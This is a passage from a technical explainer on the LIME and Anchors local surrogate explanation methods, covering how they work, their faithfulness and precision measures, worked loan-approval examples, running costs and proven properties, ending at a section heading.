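# LIME and Anchors: how faithful local surrogate explanations are, and how well people understand feature weights and if-then rules

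## What local surrogate explanations are and what it means for one to work

A local surrogate explanation is a simple description of how a complicated machine-learning model behaves on inputs close to a given input. It is meant for people who face a single prediction, such as one about a loan, a patient or a film review, from a model too large to read. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives the description as a list of features with weights, and Anchors gives it as an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They published *Anchors* (2018) as a correction of it, arguing that a reader cannot tell which other inputs the weights apply to.

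### One prediction, two kinds of answer

Lending Club, an American company, matched borrowers with lenders online. For the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used its records to build a model that predicts whether a loan will go well or end in late payment or default. The model combines 400 decision trees, too many for a person to follow. For one loan it predicted "good loan", and Anchors explained the prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor: if the borrower's FICO score (a US credit score) is between 649 and 699 and the loan amount is between $5,400 and $10,000, the model predicts a good loan.

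LIME explains a prediction quite differently, by giving feature weights. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues, 2021) applied it to another model of Lending Club loans. For a loan that this model classed as "fully paid", LIME returned ten features, each with a signed weight. The borrower had paid $18,127.90 so far, above a cut-off of $13,550.68, which pushed the prediction towards "fully paid". So did the absence of recoveries, which are money the lender collects after writing off a loan. A loan amount above $10,000 pushed the prediction slightly towards "default".

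Anyone who knows lending should see a problem with that list. Lenders don't have payments to date or recoveries until after they have made the loan, so a model that relies on them is no use for deciding on an application, however accurate it looks. LIME's inventors meant it to help people find flaws like this. They describe a medical data set in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis, which is very hard to notice in the raw data but easy to notice in a list of weights.

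Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, ran LIME and Anchors on the same applicant, from a German data set of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad creditors. The anchor was the rule that if the credit history is "critical account" and the duration is at most 18 months, then the decision is 0. LIME gave the duration a weight of 0.11, meaning that a longer duration would have moved the model's output on average 0.11 away from decision 0. Guidotti and colleagues thought this harder to follow than a rule, though they were proposing a rule-based method of their own.

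### What the methods need from the model

Both methods treat the model, f, as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs without using anything about how it works inside. LIME's inventors argued for separating the explanation from the model in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). Many of the most accurate models are unreadable anyway. A method that needs only queries will also work on future models, and it lets people compare several models through explanations of the same form. This approach assumes that someone can query the model freely. Guidotti and colleagues consider that assumption safe in a court case or in a company that is stress-testing a component. It seems much less safe for a rejected applicant, who gets only one answer.

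The explanations are also local. A global explanation covers the general patterns in a model's behaviour, while a local one covers a single decision, such as why a model rejected a particular loan application (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*). In the Lending Club model, the credit score alone determined the prediction when it was very low or very high, but in between the loan amount counted too. So how much the loan amount matters has no single answer for the whole model, though it may well have one for a given borrower.

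A local surrogate explanation relies on the model behaving simply near the input being explained. Often it does, even when the model is complicated overall. The boundary between good and bad loans, for example, can twist a great deal across all possible borrowers and still look simple near any one of them. But the LIME paper acknowledges that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful list of weights may not exist.

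Both methods describe the model using features that people can recognise, even when the model itself uses features they can't, such as the individual numbers that represent a word inside a neural network. For text, the features are the presence or absence of each word. For images, they are the presence or absence of patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For tables, the software divides each numerical column into bins, so that a weight applies to a range of values rather than the whole column. LIME uses four bins per column by default, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020).

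Binning can hide differences that affect the model's output. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) describes the usual coding, in which a feature is 1 if an input falls in the same bin as the explained case and 0 otherwise. If the applicant wants $8,000, requests for $2,000 and $30,000 can both be coded as 0, although the model may treat them in opposite ways. Some behaviour can't be explained with these binary features at all. For example, no list of present and absent image patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

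LIME and Anchors both test how f behaves near an input x by running f on altered copies of x, written z. The random process that makes the copies is called the perturbation distribution, D. LIME fits weights to the results, and Anchors searches for a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. For a sentence, LIME drops words, and Anchors replaces them with random words of the same part of speech. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches, and Anchors covers them with another picture. For a table, Anchors keeps the values that satisfy the rule and fills in the rest of the row from real data.

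The choice of D determines which neighbourhood counts as local. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this choice among the hidden assumptions behind feature weights and say that no method of assigning such weights is free of assumptions. Rules also depend on the choice of D. An anchor that holds for 95% of altered copies can fail more often on actual loan applicants if the copies do not resemble them.

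### Why rules came after weights

Suppose a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. That weight is accurate for sentences close to this one. A reader who applies it to a review containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push the prediction towards positive there too. The list of weights doesn't show where the weight stops being accurate. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an early version of Anchors from the same year as LIME, points out that even when weights are locally faithful, it is hard to know what the local region is.

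An anchor's conditions show the reader when it applies. If "not" and "bad" both occur in a review, the model almost always predicts "positive"; if either word is missing, the rule gives no information about the prediction. However, some anchors are nearly useless. One example in *Anchors* is a man whose predicted salary is close to the model's dividing line. His anchor needs nine of the twelve attributes in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that feature weights may be the better explanation in such cases.

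### Three questions that often run together

People who say an explanation "works" may mean that it is true of the model, that readers understand it correctly, or that readers can predict the model's outputs after seeing it. An explanation can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

An explanation is faithful if its claims are true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when it is presented to a judge. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning process. A local surrogate cannot establish this, because two programs can produce identical outputs by different steps, and a method that uses only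 outputs cannot distinguish them. Assuming that models with the same predictions reason in the same way would close this gap, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, though they do not endorse it. Without it, a LIME list or an anchor can be faithful only to the model's behaviour.

Even so, faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so the two will differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to know how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because tests of it rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

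A true explanation can also mislead someone who reads its numbers correctly. For example, a credit applicant might see a negative weight beside a feature and conclude that raising the feature's value would improve the score. The weight describes how the feature's current value contributes to the score, and does not by itself show what would happen if that value rose. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) document this mistake in *Explanation Navigator* for weights from SHAP, a method related to LIME.

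Testing whether explanations make people better at some task can't replace the other two questions, because an explanation can help people even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the punctuation highlights and make better decisions, yet every highlight is false as an account of what drove the output. In this example, users are spotting the model's errors. Predicting the model's output is a stricter test, since false beliefs about a model should lead to wrong predictions of it. But people can also pass that test without an explanation. Most would guess that a borrower with a terrible credit score gets an unfavorable prediction, so an experiment needs a round without explanations for comparison.

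### The measures

The table uses the Lending Club anchor where it can. The figures in its last column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the claims in an explanation are true of the model | A list has the loan amount pushing towards "bad loan", and for this borrower an amount outside that bin does improve the prediction |
| Fidelity | Numerical agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's on sampled inputs; one measure of faithfulness | On 1,000 altered copies of an application, the two agree 940 times |
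| Precision of a rule | Share of inputs satisfying the rule to which the model gives the same prediction as to x | Of 100 loans inside the rule's ranges, the model predicts "good loan" for 96 |
| Coverage of a rule | Share of inputs to which the rule applies | 8 loans in 100 fall inside the ranges |
| Human precision | Share of a person's confident predictions of the model's output that are right | A person commits to an answer on 6 loans out of 10 and gets 5 right: 83% |
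| Perceived coverage | Share of inputs on which a person ventures a prediction instead of answering "I don't know" | The same person: 60% |
| Forward simulation | A test in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input | Score 670, loan of $8,000: good or bad? |
| Counterfactual simulation | A test in which a person predicts the effect of a change to an input, or chooses a change that alters the output | What change would turn this borrower's prediction to "bad loan"? |

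For rules, Ribeiro and colleagues define precision and coverage exactly. Let A(z) be 1 when z satisfies the rule A and 0 when it does not, with z drawn from D. Then:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) given A(z) = 1 )

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

Either precision or coverage is easy to raise alone. A rule that repeats every detail of x has perfect precision but applies to almost no inputs. Removing all its conditions makes it apply to every input, but its precision falls to the share of inputs that get the same prediction as x. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision very probably meets a threshold, which is 95% in the paper's examples.

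Human precision and human coverage also need to be read together. Ribeiro and colleagues treat precision as more important, because people who are confident but often wrong can hardly claim to understand a model. That is reasonable, but someone who answers "I don't know" for 49 loans and gets the fiftieth right has a human precision of 100%.

Forward and counterfactual simulation both come from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In their counterfactual test, a person works out what must change for the model to give a desired output. In the version used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the person sees an input that has already changed and predicts the new output. The choice of task affects any comparison of weights and rules. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, say an advantage of rules is that they give explicit thresholds at which the result will change. This is true of the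 decision trees in their experiments, which cover both sides of every threshold, but not of an anchor. If the borrower with the score of 670 asks for $12,000 instead of $8,000, the anchor no longer applies, but the model may still predict a good loan. LIME's weights give at least a rough hint about changes, since each one estimates how far the output moves, on average, when a feature leaves its bin.

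## How LIME computes feature weights and how Anchors finds a rule

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either low debt or a long credit history. One applicant has all three, so the model approves the loan. This model is simple enough that a reader can compare what LIME and Anchors return with what the model really does. It also contains an "or", which neither method can express, because LIME adds up weights and an anchor joins its conditions with "and".

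### From an input to ones and zeros

LIME first represents the input x as a row of ones, one for each feature. The applicant's row is 1, 1, 1, for their current income, debt and history brackets. Each altered copy z gets a row z′, with a 0 for each feature of x that it no longer has. A copy with debt in a different bracket becomes 1, 0, 1.

The surrogate receives only these ones and zeros, while the model receives the copy itself, with actual numbers or words. LIME therefore has to turn each 0 back into input the model can process, and it does this differently for tables, text and images.

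For a table, LIME splits each column into four bins that each hold a quarter of some reference data. To make a copy, it picks one of the four bins at random for each column, with equal probability, and draws a number inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that the copies depend on the applicant only through the bins, so two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. It also points out that LIME ignores any correlation between columns because it draws each one separately. If income and loan size rise together in the real data, the copies will still include large loans to people with low incomes.

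Most copies are also quite far from the applicant. In a table with ten columns, a copy keeps the applicant's bin in two or three columns on average, and in all ten about once in a million draws. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) similarly argues that because LIME bins the data before sampling, the sample looks more like a global neighbourhood than a local one, and only the weighting in the next step focuses it on x again.

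The text version of LIME makes altered copies of a document by deleting words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure. LIME first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to the document's total equally likely, and then picks which words to delete. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times, a copy has either all ten or none. For a review with thirty distinct words, about as many copies lack two words as lack twenty.

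For images, LIME divides the picture into patches with an algorithm called quickshift. It then randomly keeps or replaces each patch, with equal probability (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). By default, it fills a replaced patch with that patch's average colour, but the user can choose another colour. With the default, a patch of plain blue sky looks almost the same after it is replaced, so its weight can be near zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

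### How much each copy counts

LIME gives each copy a weight according to its proximity to x, so that near copies influence the result more than distant ones. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp( −dist(x, z)² / σ² )

The width σ, or bandwidth, sets how quickly a copy loses influence as it gets further from x. The documentation of the LIME package, the Python software that most people mean by "LIME", gives these defaults, filled in here from the analyses of the three versions:

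| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is | a value in the same quarter of the data as x | a distinct word | a patch of similar pixels |
| Chance of losing it | 3 in 4 | varies from copy to copy | 1 in 2 |
| Number of copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Bandwidth | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| What the user usually sees | up to ten weights | up to ten weights | the five patches with the largest positive weights |

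(The text code lists its bandwidth as 25, because it multiplies distances by 100.)

These defaults define "local" very differently. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* writes the kernel as exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of columns in which the copy has left the applicant's bin and ν is the bandwidth. With the documented bandwidth, a copy that differs from the applicant in every column still gets 41% as much weight as one that differs in none, however many columns there are. The paper gives the default bandwidth as √(0.75 × columns), which would raise the figure to 51%. With either bandwidth, the kernel discounts distant copies only mildly. It also measures distance in bins, so an income one dollar across a bin's edge counts as just as far away as an income ten times as high.

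With text, the kernel is much stricter. A copy that has lost a tenth of its words counts 98% as much as the original, one that has lost half counts 50%, and one that has lost nine tenths counts 2%. The image version uses the same kernel, but it has little effect there because the coin flips remove about half the patches in most copies. In a picture with 72 patches, the number in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's examples, about 95% of copies lack between 28 and 44 patches, and these all count between roughly 30% and 70% as much as the original. LIME's image explanations therefore describe how the model treats half-erased pictures.

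Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's bandwidth, and the choice can change the sign of a word's weight. When they applied LIME to one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

### Fitting the weights

LIME now has a few thousand rows of ones and zeros, the model's output for each copy and a proximity weight for each. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, such as the probability of approval. Ribeiro and colleagues state the general problem as choosing, from a family G of simple models, the surrogate g that minimises

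L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME's usual choice for g is a linear formula, an intercept plus one weight for each feature that is present, and its choice for L is the weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over all the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω a hard limit, though it could be a smooth penalty. Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. K is the largest number of features the reader can handle.

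Finding the best K features exactly would take far too long. A review with thirty different words has 593,775 possible sets of six words. The 2016 paper uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which forces many of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until K features have non-zero weights, then refits those K by least squares without the penalty.

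The package instead adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. If the user asks for more, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so shrinks them towards zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that with 5,000 copies this penalty makes practically no difference until it is set to about a thousand times its default.

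*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews the many variants of LIME and sorts them by the step they modify and the problem they try to solve. Two papers that report results "for LIME" may have used noticeably different procedures, so the settings matter when comparing them.

Along with the weights, the LIME software computes the intercept, R² (the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for), and the surrogate's prediction for x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful the explanation is, which a bar chart of weights doesn't provide.

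### The loan explained with weights

Three features can be kept or dropped in only eight ways, so sampling is unnecessary. The table lists all eight patterns with the model's decision (1 for approval) and the outputs of two linear surrogates. The first surrogate weights every pattern equally. The second halves a pattern's weight for each dropped feature, so the pattern with all three dropped has one eighth the weight of the applicant's own.

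| High income | Low debt | Long history | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| no | no | no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

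When all patterns count equally, the least-squares fit gives high income a weight of 0.75, low debt 0.25 and long history 0.25, with an intercept of −0.25. In this case, each feature's weight is the model's average output with the feature minus its average output without it. The model approves three of the four patterns with high income and none of the four without it, so high income gets 0.75. It approves two of the four patterns with low debt and one of the four without it, so low debt gets 0.25. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* derives the same relation for real tables when the bandwidth is very wide.

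The weights correctly show that income matters most, that all three features help, and that debt and history are equally important. But the surrogate's R² is 0.73, so it misses about a quarter of the variation. Its weights don't show that low debt and long history can substitute for each other, or that neither helps without a high income. For an applicant with a high income but neither low debt nor a long history, the surrogate returns 0.50, which suggests an even chance of approval, but the model always rejects that applicant.

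Making the fit more local with the halving kernel changes the weights for income, debt and history to 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22, and the intercept to −0.30. R², computed with the same pattern weights, rises to 0.82. However, the surrogate now gives 1.04 at the applicant's own position, which can't be a probability. For the applicant with only a high income, its output moves from 0.50 to 0.59, further from the correct answer of 0. If the kernel shrinks further, the weight on income approaches 1 and the weights on debt and history approach 0, because an applicant with all three advantages can lose either low debt or a long history without changing the prediction. An applicant shown these very local weights would think that debt and history are irrelevant, which is true if only one of them changes but false if both do.

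The package's defaults for tables give different weights again. Suppose each condition holds only in the applicant's own bin and fails in the other three. A copy then has a one in four chance of keeping each advantage, and with the documented bandwidth and many copies, the weights are about 0.52, 0.21 and 0.21. The surrogate's output for the applicant is 0.82. The weight on income has therefore ranged from 0.52 to 0.89 for the same model and applicant, only because LIME made and weighted the copies differently. The order of the features stayed the same, so it is probably more trustworthy than the numbers.

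### What Anchors searches for

Anchors wants the widest coverage it can get from a rule whose precision very probably reaches a threshold, τ. It has to settle for "very probably" because precision depends on the model's behaviour on every possible copy, and Anchors can only estimate it from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as:

maximise cov(A) subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With τ set to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, Anchors should be at least 95% confident that the model gives the same prediction for at least 95% of the copies that satisfy the rule.

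Unlike LIME, Anchors uses only the predicted class, so a fall in the probability of approval from 0.99 to 0.51 has no effect, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete change. For tabular data, LIME draws each column separately, while Anchors takes all the columns outside the rule from a single real row, which preserves the correlations among those columns.

Trying every rule is out of the question, since a review with thirty different words has about a billion possible anchors. Anchors instead builds rules up from nothing:

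1. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It extends each rule it is holding by one more condition that x satisfies, in every possible way.
3. It estimates the precision of these candidates by querying the model, and keeps the B most precise.
4. If one of them meets the precision requirement and has wider coverage than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor.
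5. The process repeats from step 2 until no candidate could beat the best anchor's coverage.

The stopping rule works because adding a condition to a rule never increases its coverage. Once the search has found an anchor that covers 25% of copies, it can discard any candidate that covers 25% or less, along with every longer rule built from that candidate.

Keeping several rules at once is called beam search, and B is the width of the beam. The paper uses a width of 10. With a width of 1, the search is greedy. It picks the best single condition, then the best addition to it, and can't undo an early mistake. If two conditions are weak separately but decisive together, a greedy search may never try them as a pair, while a beam of 10 has a fair chance of keeping at least one of them until the other can be added.

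As with LIME, the software for Anchors differs from the paper. Seldon's *anchor tabular* documentation, which covers a widely used implementation in its Alibi library, lists a default beam width of 1 and sets δ to 0.1. For text, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that the official code looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, on the grounds that short rules tend to apply more often. Ribeiro and colleagues also aimed for the shortest rule in the 2016 paper that introduced anchors. By default, the official code also replaces missing words with the placeholder "UNK" instead of the random words described in the 2018 paper. A rule that holds for strange sentences such as "The food is UNK" might not hold for real reviews.

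### Deciding where to spend the queries

Step 3 takes most of the computation. A few queries are enough to rule out a poor candidate, but telling two good ones apart may take hundreds, so testing every candidate on the same number of copies would be wasteful. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and wants to find the best one with as few coins as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and pulling its lever means drawing one copy that satisfies the rule and querying the model. The payout is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so a machine's average payout is the precision of its rule.

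Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of every candidate rule. To find the best rule, it draws two new copies in each round, one for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It samples for these two because their order is most in doubt. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than ε above the first rule's lower bound. The paper sets ε to 0.1, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within 0.1 of the highest precision among the candidates. For a beam of ten, the algorithm separates the ten best candidates from the rest in the same way.

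Anchors uses the tolerance of 0.1 only to choose which rules to carry forward, so it doesn't loosen the threshold τ of 0.95. Before accepting a rule, Anchors checks it separately, sampling until the rule's lower bound is above τ or its upper bound is below τ.

The "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are, from which the algorithm calculates its bounds. After n queries in which a share p of the predictions stayed the same, a true precision of q remains plausible as long as

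n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

stays below a certain limit. For one rule, tested once with δ at 0.05, a limit of ln(1/0.05), or about 3, is reasonable. If every query so far has returned the same prediction, 59 queries are enough to rule out a precision below 0.95. If 96% of them have, it takes about 2,700. The real algorithm needs somewhat more in both cases, because its bounds must hold for many rules at once, but the contrast remains. Rules that are clearly good or clearly bad are cheap to judge, and rules just above or below the threshold are expensive.

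### The loan explained with a rule

Take the eight patterns again, all equally likely. The empty rule has a precision of 0.375, since the model approves three patterns out of eight. Adding one condition gives three candidates:

- "High income" has a precision of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.5.
- "Low debt" has a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.5.
- "Long history" has the same figures as "low debt".

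None of these reaches 0.95, so the search adds another condition. "High income and low debt" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. Its precision is 1 because the model approves both patterns that satisfy it. "High income and long history" has the same precision and coverage. The precision of "low debt and long history" stays at 0.5. Adding the third condition to either of the first two pairs would only halve its coverage, so the search ends with two equally good anchors, and the user sees one.

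The algorithm in the 2018 paper replaces its best anchor only if it finds one with strictly wider coverage. When two rules tie, it therefore keeps the one it checked first, and nothing about the model or the applicant affects the choice. Lopardo and colleagues report similar behavior in the official code for text, which picks at random when several anchors meet the criteria. They add that this happens more often with easy predictions, where many rules qualify.

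The anchor has an advantage over the weights here because it is exactly true and requires no arithmetic. Anyone with a high income and low debt gets the loan, whatever their history. But an applicant who reads "high income and low debt" could easily conclude that paying down the debt secured the loan and that the long history played no part. Had the other rule come up, the same applicant would have concluded the opposite. Both conclusions are wrong, since this applicant could have lost either the low debt or the long history and still got the loan. An anchor gives sufficient conditions for the prediction, which people can easily mistake for necessary ones. Despite their faults, the weights show that debt and history both count, and count equally.

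The rule also depends on the data used to make the copies. Suppose that among real applicants with a high income, 90% have low debt and 60% have a long history, independently of each other. Only 4% then lack both, so "high income" alone has a precision of 0.96. It passes the threshold and covers more applicants than either of the longer rules, so Anchors would return it. This rule is a fair summary of what usually happens, but it would mislead someone with a high income, heavy debt and a short history, who would expect to get the loan and be turned down.

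### Why borderline predictions get long rules

If an input is close to the model's decision boundary, small changes to it can flip the prediction, and an anchor has to rule out nearly all the changes that do so. Each change it rules out requires another condition, and each condition reduces the anchor's coverage.

Coverage falls steeply as an anchor needs more conditions. For example, suppose a model approves anyone with at least six of twelve yes-or-no features in their favour. An applicant has all twelve, and each copy of the applicant keeps or loses each feature with equal chance. Fixing any three features gives a precision of 0.91, which is too low, while fixing four gives 0.96, so the anchor has four conditions and covers one copy in 16. If the model instead requires eleven favourable features, the same applicant still passes but can lose only one. Fixing ten features then gives a precision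 of 0.75, so the anchor needs eleven conditions and covers one copy in 2,048.

The anchor with nine conditions in the 2018 paper is an example of this. The model gave that man a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that very rare classes can cause the same problem. When nearly every copy falls into some other class, it takes many conditions to keep the prediction unchanged. A long anchor shows that the case is borderline, but little else. LIME is more informative here because it uses the probability, so it can show that one feature moves it by 0.10 and another by 0.02 even if either change would flip the label.

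In principle the search can always find a rule, since one that repeats every detail of x has perfect precision. This may not hold once the software has divided the numbers into bins. Suppose the model rejects applicants who owe more than $10,000, and one bin runs from $8,000 to $12,000. For an applicant who owes $9,000, even a rule that fixes the bin for every feature will include people whom the model rejects, and its precision may stay below 0.95. Seldon warns about this and says that its library then returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that failed. Such a rule looks like any other anchor, so a user needs to check the precision printed with it.

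### What the computation costs

Both methods spend nearly all their running time querying the model. LIME's running time is predictable because the user sets the number of altered copies of the input in advance. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by the image classifier Inception took around ten minutes. These times don't depend on the size of the data set.

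The number of queries Anchors will need isn't known in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that the explanations in their 2018 paper took "a few seconds to few minutes". They also warned that the bandit can need very many queries to separate two nearly equal candidates, and suggested loosening the tolerance or capping the number of samples. Long rules also need more queries, because each extra condition requires another round of candidates.

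Much larger models have made the problem worse. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) timed Anchors and their own faster version of it on six models. The times are averages for one explanation.

| Model and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.8× |
| Small neural network, income | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.9× |
| Random forest, income | 8.5 s | 4.0 s | 2.1× |
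| Random forest, film reviews | 32 s | 19 s | 1.7× |
| YOLOv8, images | 61 s | 32 s | 1.9× |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), film reviews | 513 s | 59 s | 8.7× |

Computing one anchor takes from a fifth of a second to more than eight minutes, depending almost entirely on the model and the kind of data. Yu and colleagues report that it can take several hours in some settings. If the model is a paid service, every query also costs money. This range may slightly understate Anchors' running time, because Yu and colleagues ran both methods with δ at 0.6, which they describe as the default, while the 2018 paper used 0.05. A lower δ is a stricter confidence requirement and takes more queries.

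MAnchors saves time by reusing rules from earlier explanations. While Anchors builds a rule, it passes through shorter rules that apply widely but aren't yet precise enough. For each input it explains from scratch, MAnchors stores one of these shorter rules, with a precision of about 0.8. When a new input arrives, it looks for a similar stored input and adapts that input's rule. Suppose it has explained why a model labelled "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" as positive, and has stored the rule "best". For the new sentence "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", it replaces "best" with the closest word available, "nice". It then adds conditions in the usual way until the precision reaches 0.95. With Llama, this cut the number of queries by 87%.

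The rules are about as precise as those from ordinary Anchors because the final check on precision is the same. But for Llama, the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4 and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, because a borrowed starting point sometimes includes a condition that the new input didn't need. In a further test with Gemma, a smaller language model from Google, the time per explanation of a film review fell from 270 to 59 seconds, but coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13.

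The time saved also depends on having explained similar inputs before. Yu and colleagues found that the memory fills up within about 100 inputs per category, so a bank that explains thousands of decisions would benefit almost from the start. Someone who wants a single prediction explained would still have to wait for the full search.

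## What has been proved about their faithfulness

In the loan example, LIME's weight on income ranged from 0.52 to 0.89, and Anchors could have returned either of two equally good rules. One example can't show whether this is typical. Since 2020, several groups have proved results for whole classes of models, but ordinary use of the software violates many of the assumptions in these proofs.

### LIME on a model that needs no explanation

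There is little reason to trust a method on an opaque model if it can't explain one that people already understand. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) therefore applies LIME to a linear model, f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, and calculates the weights it returns when the number of perturbed copies of the input is large. The model's gradient is the list of slopes a₁, a₂ and so on, which give how fast the output rises with each feature.

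LIME's weight on a feature provably equals the feature's slope times a factor that depends on the bandwidth, the bins and the position of the input x, but not on the model. Features that the model ignores have a slope of zero, so their weights are also zero, apart from sampling noise.

But the factor varies between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on several models, including 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored eight other features. LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model relies on both equally. They advise readers not to take the size of the weights too seriously.

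The factor can even be zero. After LIME has weighted the copies by their distance from x, their values on any one feature form a bell curve, centred between the average of the data and the value in x. The feature's weight compares copies inside x's bin with copies outside it. If the curve is centred exactly on the middle of the bin, the copies outside lie equally far above and below, and the linear model's average output is the same inside and outside. The feature's weight is then zero, however steep the linear model's slope. In the test model, using a bandwidth of 0.53 instead of 1 gave x₂ a weight of zero.

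For a feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an x of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. By their formula, the weight is zero at a bandwidth of about 0.69 and has the opposite sign to the slope at smaller bandwidths. At these bandwidths, most of the copies that lie outside the bin and have much influence on the fit are above it. If the slope is positive, the output is higher there, so being in the bin appears to lower the output. Nearly a quarter of the values drawn from a normal distribution have a bandwidth at which the weight changes sign in this way.

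Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's output at x generally differs from f(x), even with unlimited copies.

Their setting is quite artificial. The model is linear, the data follow a bell curve with the same spread in every column, LIME measures true distances instead of counting bins, and the final fit has no penalty. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* drops most of these assumptions. Its main theorem covers the default proximity weights and any model with bounded outputs, which includes practically every model in use. As in the loan example, a feature's weight approaches the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. This now holds at any bandwidth, with each copy counted according to its proximity. Features that the model ignores still get a weight of zero.

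For a linear model, this formula reduces to the slope times the difference between the average value in x's bin and the average across the other three bins. The bandwidth drops out, so under the default weights it can't reduce a feature's weight to zero, but the bins can. Suppose the incomes that LIME draws average $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000 in the four bins. The first, second and fourth of these also average $60,000, so an applicant in the third bin gets a weight of zero on income, even if income is the only feature the model uses. With non-linear models, weights can still fall to zero at particular bandwidths, and with decision trees the paper finds artefacts that may mislead users.

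The default surrogate can't match the model everywhere either. It gives the same score to two applicants who share every bin, so if the model scores them differently, the surrogate is wrong for at least one of them.

The results on stability are more encouraging. For a table with ten columns and the default settings, if two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, each LIME weight differs by at most about 0.14 between them. That bound ignores sampling noise. The theorem's guarantee about noise is too weak to be practical because, for ten columns and a model that outputs probabilities, it requires more than 20 quadrillion copies, while the software draws 5,000. In the paper's experiments, 5,000 copies were enough to bring the weights close to their predicted values, so the formula seems a good guide even where the guarantee doesn't apply.

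### Why shrinking the neighbourhood can empty the explanation

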